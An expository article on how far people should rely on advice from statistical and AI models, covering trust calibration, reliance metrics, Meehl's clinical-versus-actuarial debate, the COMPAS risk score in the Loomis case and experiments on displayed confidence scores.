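# How far to rely on advice from statistical AI models, and whether an advisor needs values

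## What it means to rely on a statistical advisor

A statistical advisor is a system that answers questions by computing predictions from patterns in past data. The simplest are scored checklists that a clerk can add up by hand, and the most complex are large language models, the systems behind chatbots. People consult them about diagnoses, loans, parole and family quarrels, and all of them are sometimes wrong. Researchers study how people can follow the right advice without also following the wrong advice, and whether a system with no stake in the outcome can properly advise anyone.

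Suppose a traveller finds an enthusiastic hotel review and asks a classifier whether it is genuine. The classifier consists of numerical weights fitted to several hundred earlier reviews, each labelled genuine or fake. It combines the weights for the words in the new review to classify it as fake, without any information about the hotel. In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) tested how 200 people responded to a classifier of this kind that was 86% accurate.

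When a traveller asks a statistical model about a booking, the answer is a statistical prediction. It becomes advice because the traveller has a decision to make. That still leaves judgement, which means deciding what this particular case calls for, including how much one fake review matters among forty good ones, and whether anyone knows enough to answer. Some writers add that judgement requires a commitment to truth and to consequences. Researchers dispute whether any statistical model can exercise judgement. If the traveller books elsewhere because of the answer, they are relying on it, and an observer could record that behaviour. Trust is an attitude that may or may not be behind the booking.

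### Trust that matches capability

Discussions of the difference between trust and reliance usually start from *Trust in automation*, Lee and See's 2004 review of research on automation. They define trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the individual faces uncertainty and could come to harm. In their account, beliefs about a machine influence trust, trust influences the intention to use the machine, and the intention leads to reliance unless something prevents it. For example, an operator may trust an automatic controller but not use it because there is no time to switch it on, or because switching it on takes more effort than it saves.

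Lee and See's central recommendation is that trust should match what the machine can do. Their example of overtrust is the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, who did not intervene when the navigation system malfunctioned and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Their example of distrust is paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit. They add that trust should have resolution, meaning that large differences in capability produce large differences in trust, and specificity, meaning that it depends on the particular function and moment. A traveller who trusts the classifier equally on a two-line review and a two-page one may have the right amount of trust on average and still go wrong on the short reviews.

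Trust also has three bases, according to Lee and See: a machine's performance, the process by which it works, and its purpose, meaning why its designers built it and whether their intentions favour the user. If a booking site had trained the classifier to be lenient towards the site's own hotels, it might be accurate on most reviews and still deserve little trust on the basis of its purpose.

Evidence suggests that a questionnaire about trust can't show whether people rely on a system appropriately, that is, accept its advice when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. Schemmer and colleagues point out that a customer may distrust a bank advisor and still conclude that following the advice is the best option. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) compared participants' answers on a scale of trust and intentions with what they then did. Scores on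 the scale correlated moderately with following the AI's recommendation (r = .425) and accounted for about 18% of the variation. This correlation reflects how much people followed the advice, not whether the advice they followed was right. In the hotel-review experiment, people with higher trust switched more often to advice that was right but also gave in more often to advice that was wrong, so a higher trust score can accompany either better or worse decisions.

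### Calibration and discrimination

To match trust to capability, a person needs some indication of capability, and many systems attach a probability to each answer for this purpose. These probabilities can be judged on two separate properties, calibration and discrimination. Model calibration is how closely the stated confidence matches how often the model is right. For example, if a model is well calibrated, 70% of the answers it marks 70% are right. (Lee and See use "calibration" to mean a property of the person's trust.) Discrimination is how well the probabilities separate right answers from wrong ones.

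The table compares four imaginary advisors. Each gives 100 answers, of which 80 are right.

| Advisor | Stated confidence | Actually right | Expected calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 80% on all 100 | 80 of 100 | 0 | 0.160 |
| Graded | 90% on 60, 65% on 40 | 54 of 60, 26 of 40 | 0 | 0.145 |
| Graded, inflated | 99% on 60, 85% on 40 | 54 of 60, 26 of 40 | 0.134 | 0.166 |
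| Flat, inflated | 99% on all 100 | 80 of 100 | 0.190 | 0.196 |

The flat advisor assigns 80% confidence to each of 100 answers, and 80 of them are right. It is perfectly calibrated but has no discrimination, so its confidence scores don't help a user choose which 20 answers to reject.

Expected calibration error measures only calibration. To calculate it, we group the answers by stated confidence, find the gap in each group between the average stated confidence and the share of answers that were right, and average the gaps, weighted by group size. For the third advisor this gives 0.6 × 0.09 + 0.4 × 0.20 = 0.134. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability of each answer and its outcome, which is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. A lower score is better. The flat advisor scores 0.8 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.8² = 0.16.

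Neither expected calibration error nor the Brier score is sufficient alone. The flat advisor gets a perfect score on expected calibration error. The Brier score reflects both properties, but here it ranks the flat advisor slightly ahead of the graded but inflated one, which is arguably the wrong order for a user with some experience. A user who learns that the inflated advisor's 99% means 90%, and its 85% means 65%, has all the information the second advisor offers. No such correction can recover that information from the flat advisor. How people respond to confidence figures on a screen is a separate question that needs experiments.

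### Switching to right advice and resisting wrong advice

People also distinguish correct advice from incorrect advice, with or without a displayed probability, and Schemmer and colleagues proposed a way to measure how well. They ask people for an answer, show them the AI's advice, and then ask again. They count only the cases in which the first answer and the advice differed and one of them was right. If they simply counted how often people ended up with the AI's answer when it was right and a different answer when it was wrong, people would get credit or blame for cases in which they had already reached the AI's answer and the advice changed nothing.

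Relative AI reliance is how often people who first answered wrongly switch to the advice when it is right. Relative self-reliance is how often people who first answered correctly keep their answer when the advice is wrong.

Suppose a person and an AI each answer the same 100 questions, which have two possible answers each. The person alone gets 60 right, and the AI gets 80 right.

| First answers | Questions | After seeing the advice | Right in the end |
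|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 48 | keeps the answer | 48 |
| Only the AI right | 32 | switches in 24 | 24 |
| Only the person right | 12 | holds in 9 | 9 |
| Both wrong | 8 | keeps the answer | 0 |

Both shares are 75%, and the total is 81, compared with 80 from following the AI every time. According to Schemmer and colleagues, a person improves on the AI alone when the answers saved by resisting wrong advice (here 9) outnumber those lost by refusing right advice (here 8). If the person had resisted wrong advice in only 7 of the 12 cases, the total would have been 79, which is worse than following the AI every time.

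In the experiment, each participant judged 16 reviews. The researchers had picked the reviews so that the classifier was right on exactly half, and they did not tell participants how accurate it was. Participants who saw only its verdict switched to right advice in 29.6% of the relevant cases and gave in to wrong advice in 28.1%. These similar rates suggest that people mostly kept their own answers whether the advice was right or wrong, although Schemmer and colleagues take the 71.9% of cases in which people resisted wrong advice as a sign that they could recognise it. A second group also saw the words that had weighed most in the classifier's result. They switched to right advice in 38.9% of cases and gave in to wrong advice in 30.6%, which suggests they could tell the two apart to some extent, though the rise in switching to right advice was only borderline significant (p = 0.05). Average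 trust hardly differed between the groups, at 4.45 and 4.40 on a seven-point scale.

Later experiments confirm that measuring only how often people follow right advice, or only how often they resist wrong advice, can mislead. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples made people more likely to switch to right advice than explanations that listed influential features, but less likely to resist wrong advice than no explanation. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found that adding explanations in ordinary language raised an overall score for appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But people overrode wrong advice about as often with explanations (37.7%) as without them (40.0%), and the effect of explanations on how often people followed advice did not measurably depend on whether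 the advice was right. These results are consistent with people simply following more advice, whether right or wrong.

### When advice is worth following

So far every mistake has counted the same. Usually some cost more than others. Let following a piece of advice bring a gain B if it is right and a loss C if it is wrong, both measured against what the person would otherwise have done, and let p be the probability that it is right. The expected result of following is pB − (1 − p)C. This is above zero when pB is greater than (1 − p)C, which rearranges to

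p > C / (B + C).

If the possible loss from bad advice equals the possible gain from good advice, the advice is worth following when it has more than a 50% chance of being right. If the loss would be three times the gain, perhaps because the traveller must prepay for a week, the threshold is 75%. If the loss would be a quarter of the gain, the threshold is 20%, so advice with a 21% chance of being right is worth following.

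The p in this rule applies to the particular case, and the advisor's overall accuracy can be a poor estimate of it. In the 100-question example, the AI is right 80% of the time, but the person only has a choice to make when the two disagree, and in those 44 cases the AI is right 32 times, or 73%. A person with nothing else to go on should therefore switch to the AI's answer every time if the stakes are equal, but never if the threshold is 75%.

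Discrimination also helps the user here, as the four advisors from earlier show with a gain of 1 and a loss of 3. The flat advisor's 80% is above the threshold on every question, so the user follows every answer and nets 80 − 60 = 20. With the graded advisor, the user follows only the 60 answers marked 90% and nets 54 − 18 = 36. If the user takes the inflated version of the graded advisor at face value, every answer is above the threshold and the net falls back to 20.

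### A benchmark from decision theory

The rule also shows a weakness in judging reliance by whether the advice turned out right. A person who follows advice that had a 95% chance of being right, when the stakes are equal either way, has decided well even if the advice turns out wrong. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) bases its alternative on this point. It also notes a contradiction in the usual practice. People with AI assistance often score worse than the AI alone, which suggests that they use it too little, yet counting individual errors often attributes most of the loss to wrong advice that they accepted.

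The method compares people with an ideal decision-maker who sees the case, the person's first answer and the AI's answer, knows how all of these relate to the truth, and picks the answer with the higher expected payoff. In the 100-question example, if this decision-maker could always tell who was right when the person and the AI disagreed, it would score 48 + 32 + 12 = 92. The baseline is the better of two fixed policies, always following the AI or never following it, which scores 80. Combining the person's and the AI's answers could therefore add at most 12 points.

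The actual person followed the AI in 27 of the 44 disagreements (24 rightly, 3 wrongly), a reliance level of 61%. The ideal follows it in 32, or 73%. Guo and colleagues then ask how well the ideal could do if it had to follow the AI exactly as often as the person did. If the AI was right in all 27 cases where the ideal followed it, the ideal would score 48 + 27 + 12 = 87. The 5 points between 92 and 87 are reliance loss, the points lost by following the AI too seldom. The 6 points between 87 and the person's 81 are discrimination loss, the points lost by following it on the wrong occasions. These losses are 42% and 50% of the 12 available points, and the person gained the remaining 8%.

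The figure of 92 is generous, since real disagreements rarely come with a clear sign. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that estimating the ideal this way gives an upper bound, and they checked their conclusions against a more cautious estimate.

They applied the method to three published experiments. In one, by Lai and Tan, people again judged hotel reviews, and the AI was so much better than the participants that even the ideal decision-maker gained almost nothing from their answers. The experiment could therefore hardly have shown people improving on the AI. In another, Bansal and colleagues gave people law-school admission questions and an AI about as accurate as they were. Bansal and colleagues suspected that explanations failed to help because they made people rely on the AI too much. The reanalysis showed that people did follow the AI somewhat more often than the ideal decision-maker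 would, but this reduced their performance very little. Nearly all the loss came from following it on the wrong questions. To avoid that, people need information about where the AI tends to fail, which a general warning to trust it less doesn't provide.

In the third experiment, by Fogliato and colleagues, people estimated a defendant's chance of re-arrest and also gave a yes-or-no prediction. They did better at the estimate when both were scored on a common payoff scale. Evidently a person can hold a sensible probability and still convert it badly into a decision, the step that the threshold rule describes.

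Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, draw a similar distinction without the ideal decision-maker. They consider an AI that is right on 7 of 10 yes-or-no decisions and a person who follows it on 7. The amount of reliance is the same whichever three recommendations the person overrides, but the results differ. Overriding the three wrong recommendations makes all ten decisions right, while overriding three correct ones leaves only four right.

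### How studies measure reliance

Experimenters have not agreed on which of these quantities to measure. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, narrowed 729 search results to 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance by behaviour. Ten judged people by whether they ended up accepting right advice and rejecting wrong advice, whatever they had thought at first. Another ten used the approach of Schemmer and colleagues, and two used a third, which measures whether the technology's influence improved or worsened people's decisions. The most common measure, used in 16 studies, was the accuracy of final decisions, which alone cannot show whether anyone relied on the advice. Researchers have looked more for overreliance, which 13 studies reported, than for underreliance, which eight reported.

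"Overreliance" has several definitions, and three of them give different rates for the person with 100 questions. The AI was wrong on 20, and the person ended with its wrong answer on 11 of them (the 8 where both were wrong from the start and the 3 mistaken switches), or 55%. Schemmer and colleagues count only the 12 of those 20 questions that the person first answered correctly, so the rate is 3 in 12, or 25%. A formula in the appendix of Raees and Papangelis divides the same 3 by all 44 initial disagreements, which gives 7%. Guo and colleagues compare overall rates of following, and by their measure this person would be relying too little.

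*Under what influence* (Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues, 2026) lists twelve existing measures and classifies four of them as measures of mere agreement, because they ignore what the person thought beforehand. In the example, the person's final answer matches the AI's on 83 questions, but on 56 of those the person had already given the same answer before seeing any advice. The paper also wrongly describes the measure of Schemmer and colleagues as a score that can only be 0 or 1, when the original is a pair of rates that can each fall anywhere between 0 and 1.

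Measures that take account of a person's first answer require asking for it, as 20 of the 22 experiments in the review by Raees and Papangelis did. Schoeffer and colleagues object that many real decisions include no such step, and that people who have committed to an answer may cling to it. Schemmer and colleagues concede that this tendency to cling could explain the low switching in their results. All of the measures also require knowing which answers were right. This is easy for labelled hotel reviews, harder for a chatbot's open-ended text, and harder still for personal and moral advice, where, as *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) observes, there may be no single correct answer from which to compute a rate.

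## Risk formulas in parole and diagnosis

Predictions about crime and illness are easier to check than moral advice. Researchers can see whether a person released on parole comes to the attention of the police again, and a later test often confirms or refutes a diagnosis. Psychologists have therefore compared formulas with experts on such questions since the mid-twentieth century. The check is incomplete because a board that refuses parole never learns what the prisoner would have done if released.

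### How a score becomes a rate

Parole boards decide at a fixed point in a prison sentence. *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction* (Dawes, Faust and Meehl, 1993) describes Pennsylvania's board, which considered prisoners with maximum terms of two years or more once they had served half the maximum. To build a formula that predicts re-arrest for a board like this, a designer could take the files of 1,000 people released some years ago, find out which of them were arrested again within two years, and look for recorded facts that were more common among those people. The formula would give more points to facts that predict re-arrest more strongly.

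| Fact in the file | Points |
|---|---|
| First arrest before age 18 | 2 |
| Three or more convictions | 2 |
| Return to custody during an earlier release | 3 |
| Under 25 at release | 1 |

A 23-year-old man with a first arrest at 16, four convictions and no return to custody scores 5. To know what that score means, the designer has to look up what happened to earlier people with similar totals.

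| Score | People released | Arrested again | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–2 | 400 | 60 | 15% |
| 3–5 | 400 | 140 | 35% |
| 6–8 | 200 | 120 | 60% |

The prediction for the man is just his group's rearrest rate, 35%. A careful designer would also check the rates on a second set of files, since points chosen to fit one set usually predict less well on another.

### Experts against formulas

The American psychologist Paul Meehl asked in a 1954 book, *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, whether experts do better than formulas of this kind. Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, describe the two methods as ways of combining information. In the clinical method, someone thinks the case over informally, perhaps with colleagues. In the mechanical method, a fixed procedure such as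 an equation produces the prediction. Both can use the same information, including an interviewer's ratings. A formula can therefore predict better than experts and still depend on them to notice and record the information it uses.

The roughly 20 comparisons Meehl found, on subjects including academic performance and parole violations, favoured the formulas. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (2000), a meta-analysis by Grove, Zald and colleagues, pooled 136 studies of health and behaviour. Mechanical prediction was about 10% more accurate on average. It was substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, and clinicians were substantially better in 6% to 16%. In a 1996 preface that Pollock quotes in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, Meehl put the share of studies favouring the clinician lower, at no more than 5%.

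In a large share of the studies, neither method had a substantial advantage, so these figures do not show that formulas always win. When the two methods perform about equally, the formula is still preferable because a clerk can apply it in a minute.

### The broken leg

Meehl thought an expert should sometimes overrule a formula. The encyclopedia article *Paul Meehl* retells his example, in which a formula predicts that a man will go to the cinema. A psychologist who knows that the man has just broken his leg can confidently predict that he will stay at home. The broken leg is easy to verify, nearly settles the outcome, and is missing from the formula. Meehl argued that mental health professionals rarely have facts this clear, so they can rarely justify overruling a valid formula.

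A made-up example shows why the rarity matters. Suppose a formula makes yes-or-no predictions in 1,000 cases. It is wrong in all 20 cases that involve a real broken leg and right in 70% of the other 980, so it makes 686 correct predictions. An officer who overrides it only in those 20 cases raises the total to 706.

Suppose the officer also overrides the formula in 80 cases that look special but aren't. The formula was right in 56 of those and wrong in 24, so the officer gains 24 correct predictions and loses 56. The total is now 686 + 20 + 24 − 56 = 674, which is worse than never overriding. With these numbers, 50 false broken legs cancel the benefit of 20 real ones.

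People may see too many exceptions to a formula, because almost every file contains something unusual, and an unusual fact can feel decisive when it isn't. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, note that people tend to believe humans are better than algorithms at detecting exceptions. They also cite five studies from 1981 to 1999 to support the claim that people's adjustments often make algorithmic forecasts worse. That evidence comes from forecasting research in general, so it does not establish how often parole officers or doctors are wrong when they override a score.

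### Aversion and appreciation

People may also refuse to use a formula at all. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey ran five experiments with about 2,400 participants. In the first, participants acted as admissions officers and used facts such as test scores and work experience to predict how well business students had done. One group made 15 predictions and saw after each one how far off they and a statistical model had been. Other groups saw only their own results, only the model's, or neither. Everyone then chose whether their own predictions or the model's would determine their pay on ten more students.

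The model was the better choice in every experiment. People's errors were 15–29% larger than the model's in this task, and 90–97% larger in a task about airline passengers in US states. Yet participants who had seen the model's results chose it less often than those who had not. Participants who saw both sets of results were among the least likely to choose the model, even though 83% of them had watched it do better. Seeing the model's errors lowered confidence in the model in all four experiments that tested this, while seeing a person's errors lowered confidence in the person in only one.

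Part of the explanation may be that people assume, often mistakenly, that algorithms can't learn from their mistakes. In seven preregistered studies, Reich, Kaju and Maglio (2022) found that this assumption is one reason consumers avoid algorithmic advice.

Dietvorst and colleagues then tested whether people would be more willing to use a model if they had some control over its output. In the first experiment of their follow-up, 288 people predicted students' percentiles on a mathematics test, with a model that they knew was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Of those who had to take the model's predictions unchanged or not at all, 32% used it. The share rose to 76% among those who could move each prediction by up to 10 percentiles, and to 73% among those who could replace 10 of the 20 predictions. Both of these groups predicted more accurately than the group that could change nothing.

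This result is consistent with the arithmetic of broken legs, in which adjusting a good formula tends to make it worse, because the comparison here is with people who would otherwise have ignored the formula. Those who could move each prediction by up to 10 percentiles moved it by only 4.7 on average, so the formula kept most of its accuracy. In a later experiment in the same paper, limited adjustment gave better long-term results than unlimited adjustment. How much people could adjust the formula made no difference to whether they used it, so designers might win acceptance for a bad formula as easily as for a good one by giving people a token amount of control.

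Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found what looks like the opposite tendency. They measured how far people move towards advice, as a share of the distance between their first answer and the advice:

weight on advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer).

In experiments by Logg and colleagues, participants guessed a person's weight from a photograph, were told an estimate of 163 pounds, and could then revise their guess. On average, they moved 45% of the way toward the estimate when they thought it came from an algorithm, and 30% when they thought it came from other people. Someone who first guessed 143 pounds and moved 45% of the way would settle on 152. Participants also moved further toward advice from an algorithm than toward advice from people when predicting song rankings (37% against 21%) and romantic attraction (38% against 26%). When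 Logg and colleagues asked 119 researchers to predict the attraction result, the researchers on average expected people to prefer the human advice.

Logg and colleagues explain that the two sets of findings are compatible because their own participants had not seen the algorithm make mistakes. Before seeing any results, the participants of Dietvorst and colleagues also either preferred the model or were indifferent. The alternative matters as well. With the airline task from the earlier study, 88% chose the algorithm over another participant's estimate, but only 66% chose it over their own. People therefore seem fairly willing to start using an algorithm, less willing when it would replace their own judgement, and quick to abandon it once it errs. The last tendency is the most troublesome for parole boards and hospitals, because every formula that works with probabilities will err.

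People who value algorithmic advice can still rely on it far too little. In one experiment, Logg and colleagues told participants that the algorithm drew on 314 people's estimates. Participants would have been most accurate if they had adopted its answer outright, but they moved only 34% of the way towards it. Seventy national security professionals gave little weight to advice from any source, and when the advice came from an algorithm, their forecasts were less accurate than those of untrained participants. Parole officers and doctors may respond more like these professionals than like the untrained participants.

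Two meta-analyses from 2025 suggest that people's willingness to rely on AI also depends on the kind of decision. Qin, Lu and colleagues combined 163 studies covering 93 kinds of decision and found that people prefer AI only when they think it is more capable than humans and that the task doesn't call for personal treatment (MIT, *How we really judge AI*, 2025). Fraud detection meets both conditions, but medical diagnosis tends not to meet the second. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) analysed 440 effects from 76,142 participants and found that consumers were slightly averse to AI on average (d = −0.21, about a fifth of a standard deviation). They attribute much of this resistance to context and to how researchers study it.

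Even in medicine, information about performance can change people's preference for a human. In *Patients prefer artificial intelligence to a human provider*, Pezzo and Beckstead (2020) re-examined existing data and found that patients preferred the human when the two providers had equal records, but preferred the automated provider when they knew it performed better. Other researchers had taken the same data to show that patients always want a human.

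### What a Wisconsin court required judges to be told

Courts have had to decide how much weight a risk score may carry when someone's liberty depends on it. In the Supreme Court of Wisconsin's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the score came from COMPAS, a tool the company Northpointe designed for corrections departments. COMPAS uses a defendant's criminal file and an interview to score the risks of misconduct before trial, reoffending in general and violent reoffending, each from 1 to 10. Northpointe treats the weights in its formula as a trade secret.

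Eric Loomis had pleaded guilty to fleeing a traffic officer and to driving a car without its owner's consent. Prosecutors said he had also been the driver in a drive-by shooting, which he denied. He scored high on all three scales. The sentencing judge ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and the risk assessment. Loomis argued that using the assessment violated his right to due process, because he could not check how the score worked, and because it described a group instead of him and took gender into account.

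The Supreme Court upheld the sentence but restricted the use of the score. Judges may not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe the sentence should be, and it may not be the deciding factor in whether an offender can live safely under supervision in the community. A judge must also give other reasons that independently support the sentence. Any presentence report that contains a COMPAS assessment must list these limits and should give five cautions:

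- Northpointe has kept secret how it weighs the factors and determines the scores.
- The scores rest on group data, so they identify high-risk groups and not particular high-risk individuals.
- Some studies have raised the question of whether the scores disproportionately classify minority offenders as higher risk.
- The tool compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody had yet validated it on Wisconsin's population. Such tools need constant monitoring as populations change.
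- Northpointe developed it for decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, and not for sentencing.

These cautions give a judge reasons to doubt the score but no way to tell how much to doubt it. To weigh the risk, a judge would need to know how often people with a given score reoffend, and none of the cautions includes that rate. The caution about groups also applies to a judge who relies on experience of similar defendants, because that judge is reasoning from a group too, without a record of how often its members reoffended.

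The court expected judges to use discretion in each case. It cited the corrections department's forecast that staff would disagree with the risk score in about 10% of cases because of circumstances the tool doesn't capture. In the broken-leg example, overriding the formula at that rate, in 100 of 1,000 cases, made the results worse. Whether it does so in practice depends on how often officials who override the score have found a fact that, like the broken leg, justifies doing so.

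Loomis's case was a weak test of the restrictions. The sentencing judge said afterwards that he would have imposed exactly the same sentence without the score, and the Supreme Court of Wisconsin concluded that he had given the score little or no weight.

### Where values enter

Although a formula has no values of its own, the people who design and use it build theirs in, starting with their choice of which outcome to predict. The invented parole score predicts re-arrest, which depends on police activity as well as conduct. If officers patrol one district more heavily, its residents will be arrested more often for the same behaviour. In the admissions task of Dietvorst and colleagues, someone had to decide that "success" meant an equal mixture of grades, classmates' respect, the prestige of the first employer, and later promotions and raises.

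A decision may also depend on more than the predicted outcome. The Wisconsin court listed four purposes of sentencing: deterrence, rehabilitation, retribution and keeping offenders away from the public. A judge with a perfect forecast of reoffending would still have to decide how much punishment an offender deserves.

The cut-off is another value choice. Suppose the board thinks that holding someone who would have stayed out of trouble is as bad as releasing someone who goes on to cause trouble. Under the C/(B + C) rule, it should then refuse parole when the risk is above 50%, so the man with 5 points and a 35% risk is released. If it thinks wrongful detention is only half as bad as wrongful release, the threshold falls to 33% and he stays in prison, though his score hasn't changed. Doctors face the same choice when they decide what risk of disease justifies a biopsy.

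Fairness between groups requires a further choice. The court cited an analysis by the news organisation ProPublica of about 10,000 defendants in Broward County, Florida. Black defendants were more likely than white defendants to be wrongly classed as higher risk, and white defendants were more likely to be wrongly classed as low risk. Northpointe disputed the analysis. This pattern can occur even when a given score corresponds to the same risk in both groups. It occurs in the invented example if the 1,000 people belong to two groups of 500.

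| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Score 0–2 (15% arrested again) | 100 | 300 |
| Score 3–5 (35%) | 240 | 160 |
| Score 6–8 (60%) | 160 | 40 |
| All arrested again | 195 | 125 |
| Not arrested again, but scored 6–8 | 64 of 305 (21%) | 16 of 375 (4%) |
| Arrested again, but scored below 6 | 99 of 195 (51%) | 101 of 125 (81%) |

A score of 6–8 means a 60% risk in both groups. But if the board refuses parole to anyone who scores 6 or more, it wrongly detains 21% of the people in group A who would have stayed out of trouble, and only 4% of those in group B.

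A better choice of points can't generally remove the conflict. Let r be the share of a group that is arrested again, s the share of those people whom the score flags as high risk, and v the share of flagged people who are arrested again. The flagged people who are arrested again make up sr of the group, so the flagged people who are not make up sr(1 − v)/v. Dividing by everyone who is not arrested again gives

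false-alarm rate = s × r/(1 − r) × (1 − v)/v.

If two groups reoffend at different rates (r), but the score flags the same share of future offenders in each group (s) and the same share of flagged people reoffend (v), the false-alarm rates must differ. The only exceptions are a score that flags no future offenders (s = 0) or never raises a false alarm (v = 1). A parole board could equalise the false-alarm rates by setting a higher cut-off for the group with the higher false-alarm rate, but then two people with the same score could get different decisions because of their group.

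Loomis's objection about gender raised a similar conflict. A tool that includes gender can give a man a higher score than a woman with an otherwise identical record, because men reoffend more often on average. Omitting gender tends to overstate women's risk and understate men's. The court accepted the use of gender because it made the scores more accurate. It did not decide whether using gender this way would violate equal protection, because Loomis had not brought that claim.

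## Confidence scores shown beside a prediction

The cautions that Wisconsin judges receive with a risk score don't include a rate of reoffending, but many other systems show, beside each answer, the percentage chance that it is right. Researchers have tested whether people use these percentages to decide which answers to follow.

Zhang, Liao and Bellamy ran an early test of confidence displays in 2020. *Too Sure for Our Own Good* (Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants in the 2020 study were more likely to trust the model's recommendations when its confidence was above 80%, and more sceptical when it was below 60%. This is sensible if the scores are informative, but uninformative scores can mislead people who react this way.

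### Confidence that misleads

Fregosi and colleagues gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles with five possible answers each. Participants first answered alone, then saw advice labelled high, medium or low confidence (in words, not percentages) and could change their answer. The researchers had scripted the advice to be right on 10 puzzles, or 50%, compared with an average of about 26% for people working alone in a pilot. The label matched the advice on eight puzzles, with high confidence for right advice and low confidence for wrong advice. It was mismatched on seven and medium on the remaining five.

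Seeing the advice raised accuracy by 20 percentage points on the eight puzzles with suitable labels, but by only 2 points on the seven with misleading ones. The researchers also compared giving in to wrong advice with resisting it, on an index where 1 means people did both equally often. The index was 0.14 when wrong advice had a low-confidence label and 0.46 when it had a high-confidence one. Labels had a larger effect when the advice was right. A similar index for refusing right advice was 0.53 with a high-confidence label and 5.96 with a low-confidence one.

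The paper calls its two sets of puzzles calibrated and miscalibrated, but these terms mean something different when applied to a whole system. If a perfectly calibrated model gives ten answers 30% confidence, about three of them are right, and the paper would count those three as miscalibrated. Every participant saw the same advisor, whose high and low confidence labels were suitable 8 times out of 15. The experiment therefore shows that people follow confidence labels, but it can't show how they would do with a well-calibrated system. The two sets also contained different puzzles, so differences in difficulty may explain part of the gap.

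*Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024) compared whole systems that stated their confidence as percentages. In the study, 126 people judged which of three places a city photograph showed, with advice from an AI that was right 70% of the time. The AI's average stated confidence was 60% for one group (underconfident), 70% for another (calibrated) and 80% for the third (overconfident). People adopted its advice 40% of the time in the underconfident group, 57% in the calibrated group and 70% in the overconfident group. The advice improved accuracy by 11.9 points in the calibrated group, compared with 6.5 in the underconfident group and 7.2 in the overconfident group. In the underconfident group 29% of people noticed anything wrong, as did 26% in the overconfident group, and trust ratings did not differ significantly across the three groups.

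In a second experiment with another 126 people, Li and colleagues told participants whether the AI was overconfident or underconfident, and gave them a practice phase with feedback on every answer. About three-quarters of the people with a miscalibrated AI now recognised the problem. Those with the overconfident AI followed wrong advice less often, but they also rejected right advice more often, and their results did not improve significantly. They seem to have lost trust in the AI's answers as well, instead of just correcting the percentages.

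### Learning what a percentage means

With enough practice, people can learn to correct for a misleading confidence score. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, gave 200 people 50 trials each. In each trial, the participant watched coloured dots move for one second, saw the AI's answer for which colour had the most dots and its confidence score (to the nearest 10%), and said whether the AI was right. The screen immediately showed whether the participant was correct. The colours actually had equal numbers of dots, so the confidence score was the only useful clue. The AI's answers counted as right half the time.

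Each participant saw one of four kinds of confidence signal. The table gives the median confidence for right and wrong answers, and how often participants judged the AI correctly at the start and the end.

| Signal | Confidence when right | Confidence when wrong | Accuracy, trials 1–10 | Accuracy, trials 41–50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 73% | 27% | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 88% | 50% | 55% | 87% |
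| Underconfident | 50% | 12% | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 27% | 73% | 42% | 69% |

People adapted to overconfidence and underconfidence about as well as to the standard signal. Those with the overconfident signal believed 62% of the AI's wrong answers in the first ten trials and only 19% in the last ten. The reversed signal was much harder. People began below chance because they took high confidence as a sign that the AI was right, and 44% never learned the pattern, meaning that they got no more than 60% right over the last 20 trials. Fewer than 15% of people in the other conditions did that badly.

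Li and Steyvers explain the learning with a model of how a person turns the AI's reported confidence, c, into a perceived accuracy, v, which is how likely the person thinks the AI is to be right. The model uses log-odds, the logarithm of the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. A 50% chance has log-odds of 0, a 90% chance has log-odds of 2.20, and a 10% chance has −2.20. Perceived accuracy in log-odds is

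log(v / (1 − v)) = b + w × log(c / (1 − c)).

Here b is baseline trust, which raises or lowers perceived accuracy at every level of confidence, and w is sensitivity to the reported confidence. Someone with b = 0 and w = 1 takes every percentage at face value, while someone with a negative w trusts a prediction less as its reported confidence rises.

Li and Steyvers estimate that people started with b = 0.60 and w = 0.69 on average. When the AI reports 50%, the second term is zero, so v has log-odds of 0.60, or about 65%. When it reports 90%, the log-odds are 0.60 + 0.69 × 2.20 = 2.12, or about 89%. When it reports 10%, they are 0.60 − 1.52 = −0.92, or about 29%. New users therefore trust the AI about as much as a high percentage warrants, but much more than a low one does.

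After each trial the person compares what happened with what they expected. Let g be 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong. The updates are

new b = b + α_b × (g − v)

new w = w + α_w × (g − v) × log(c / (1 − c)).

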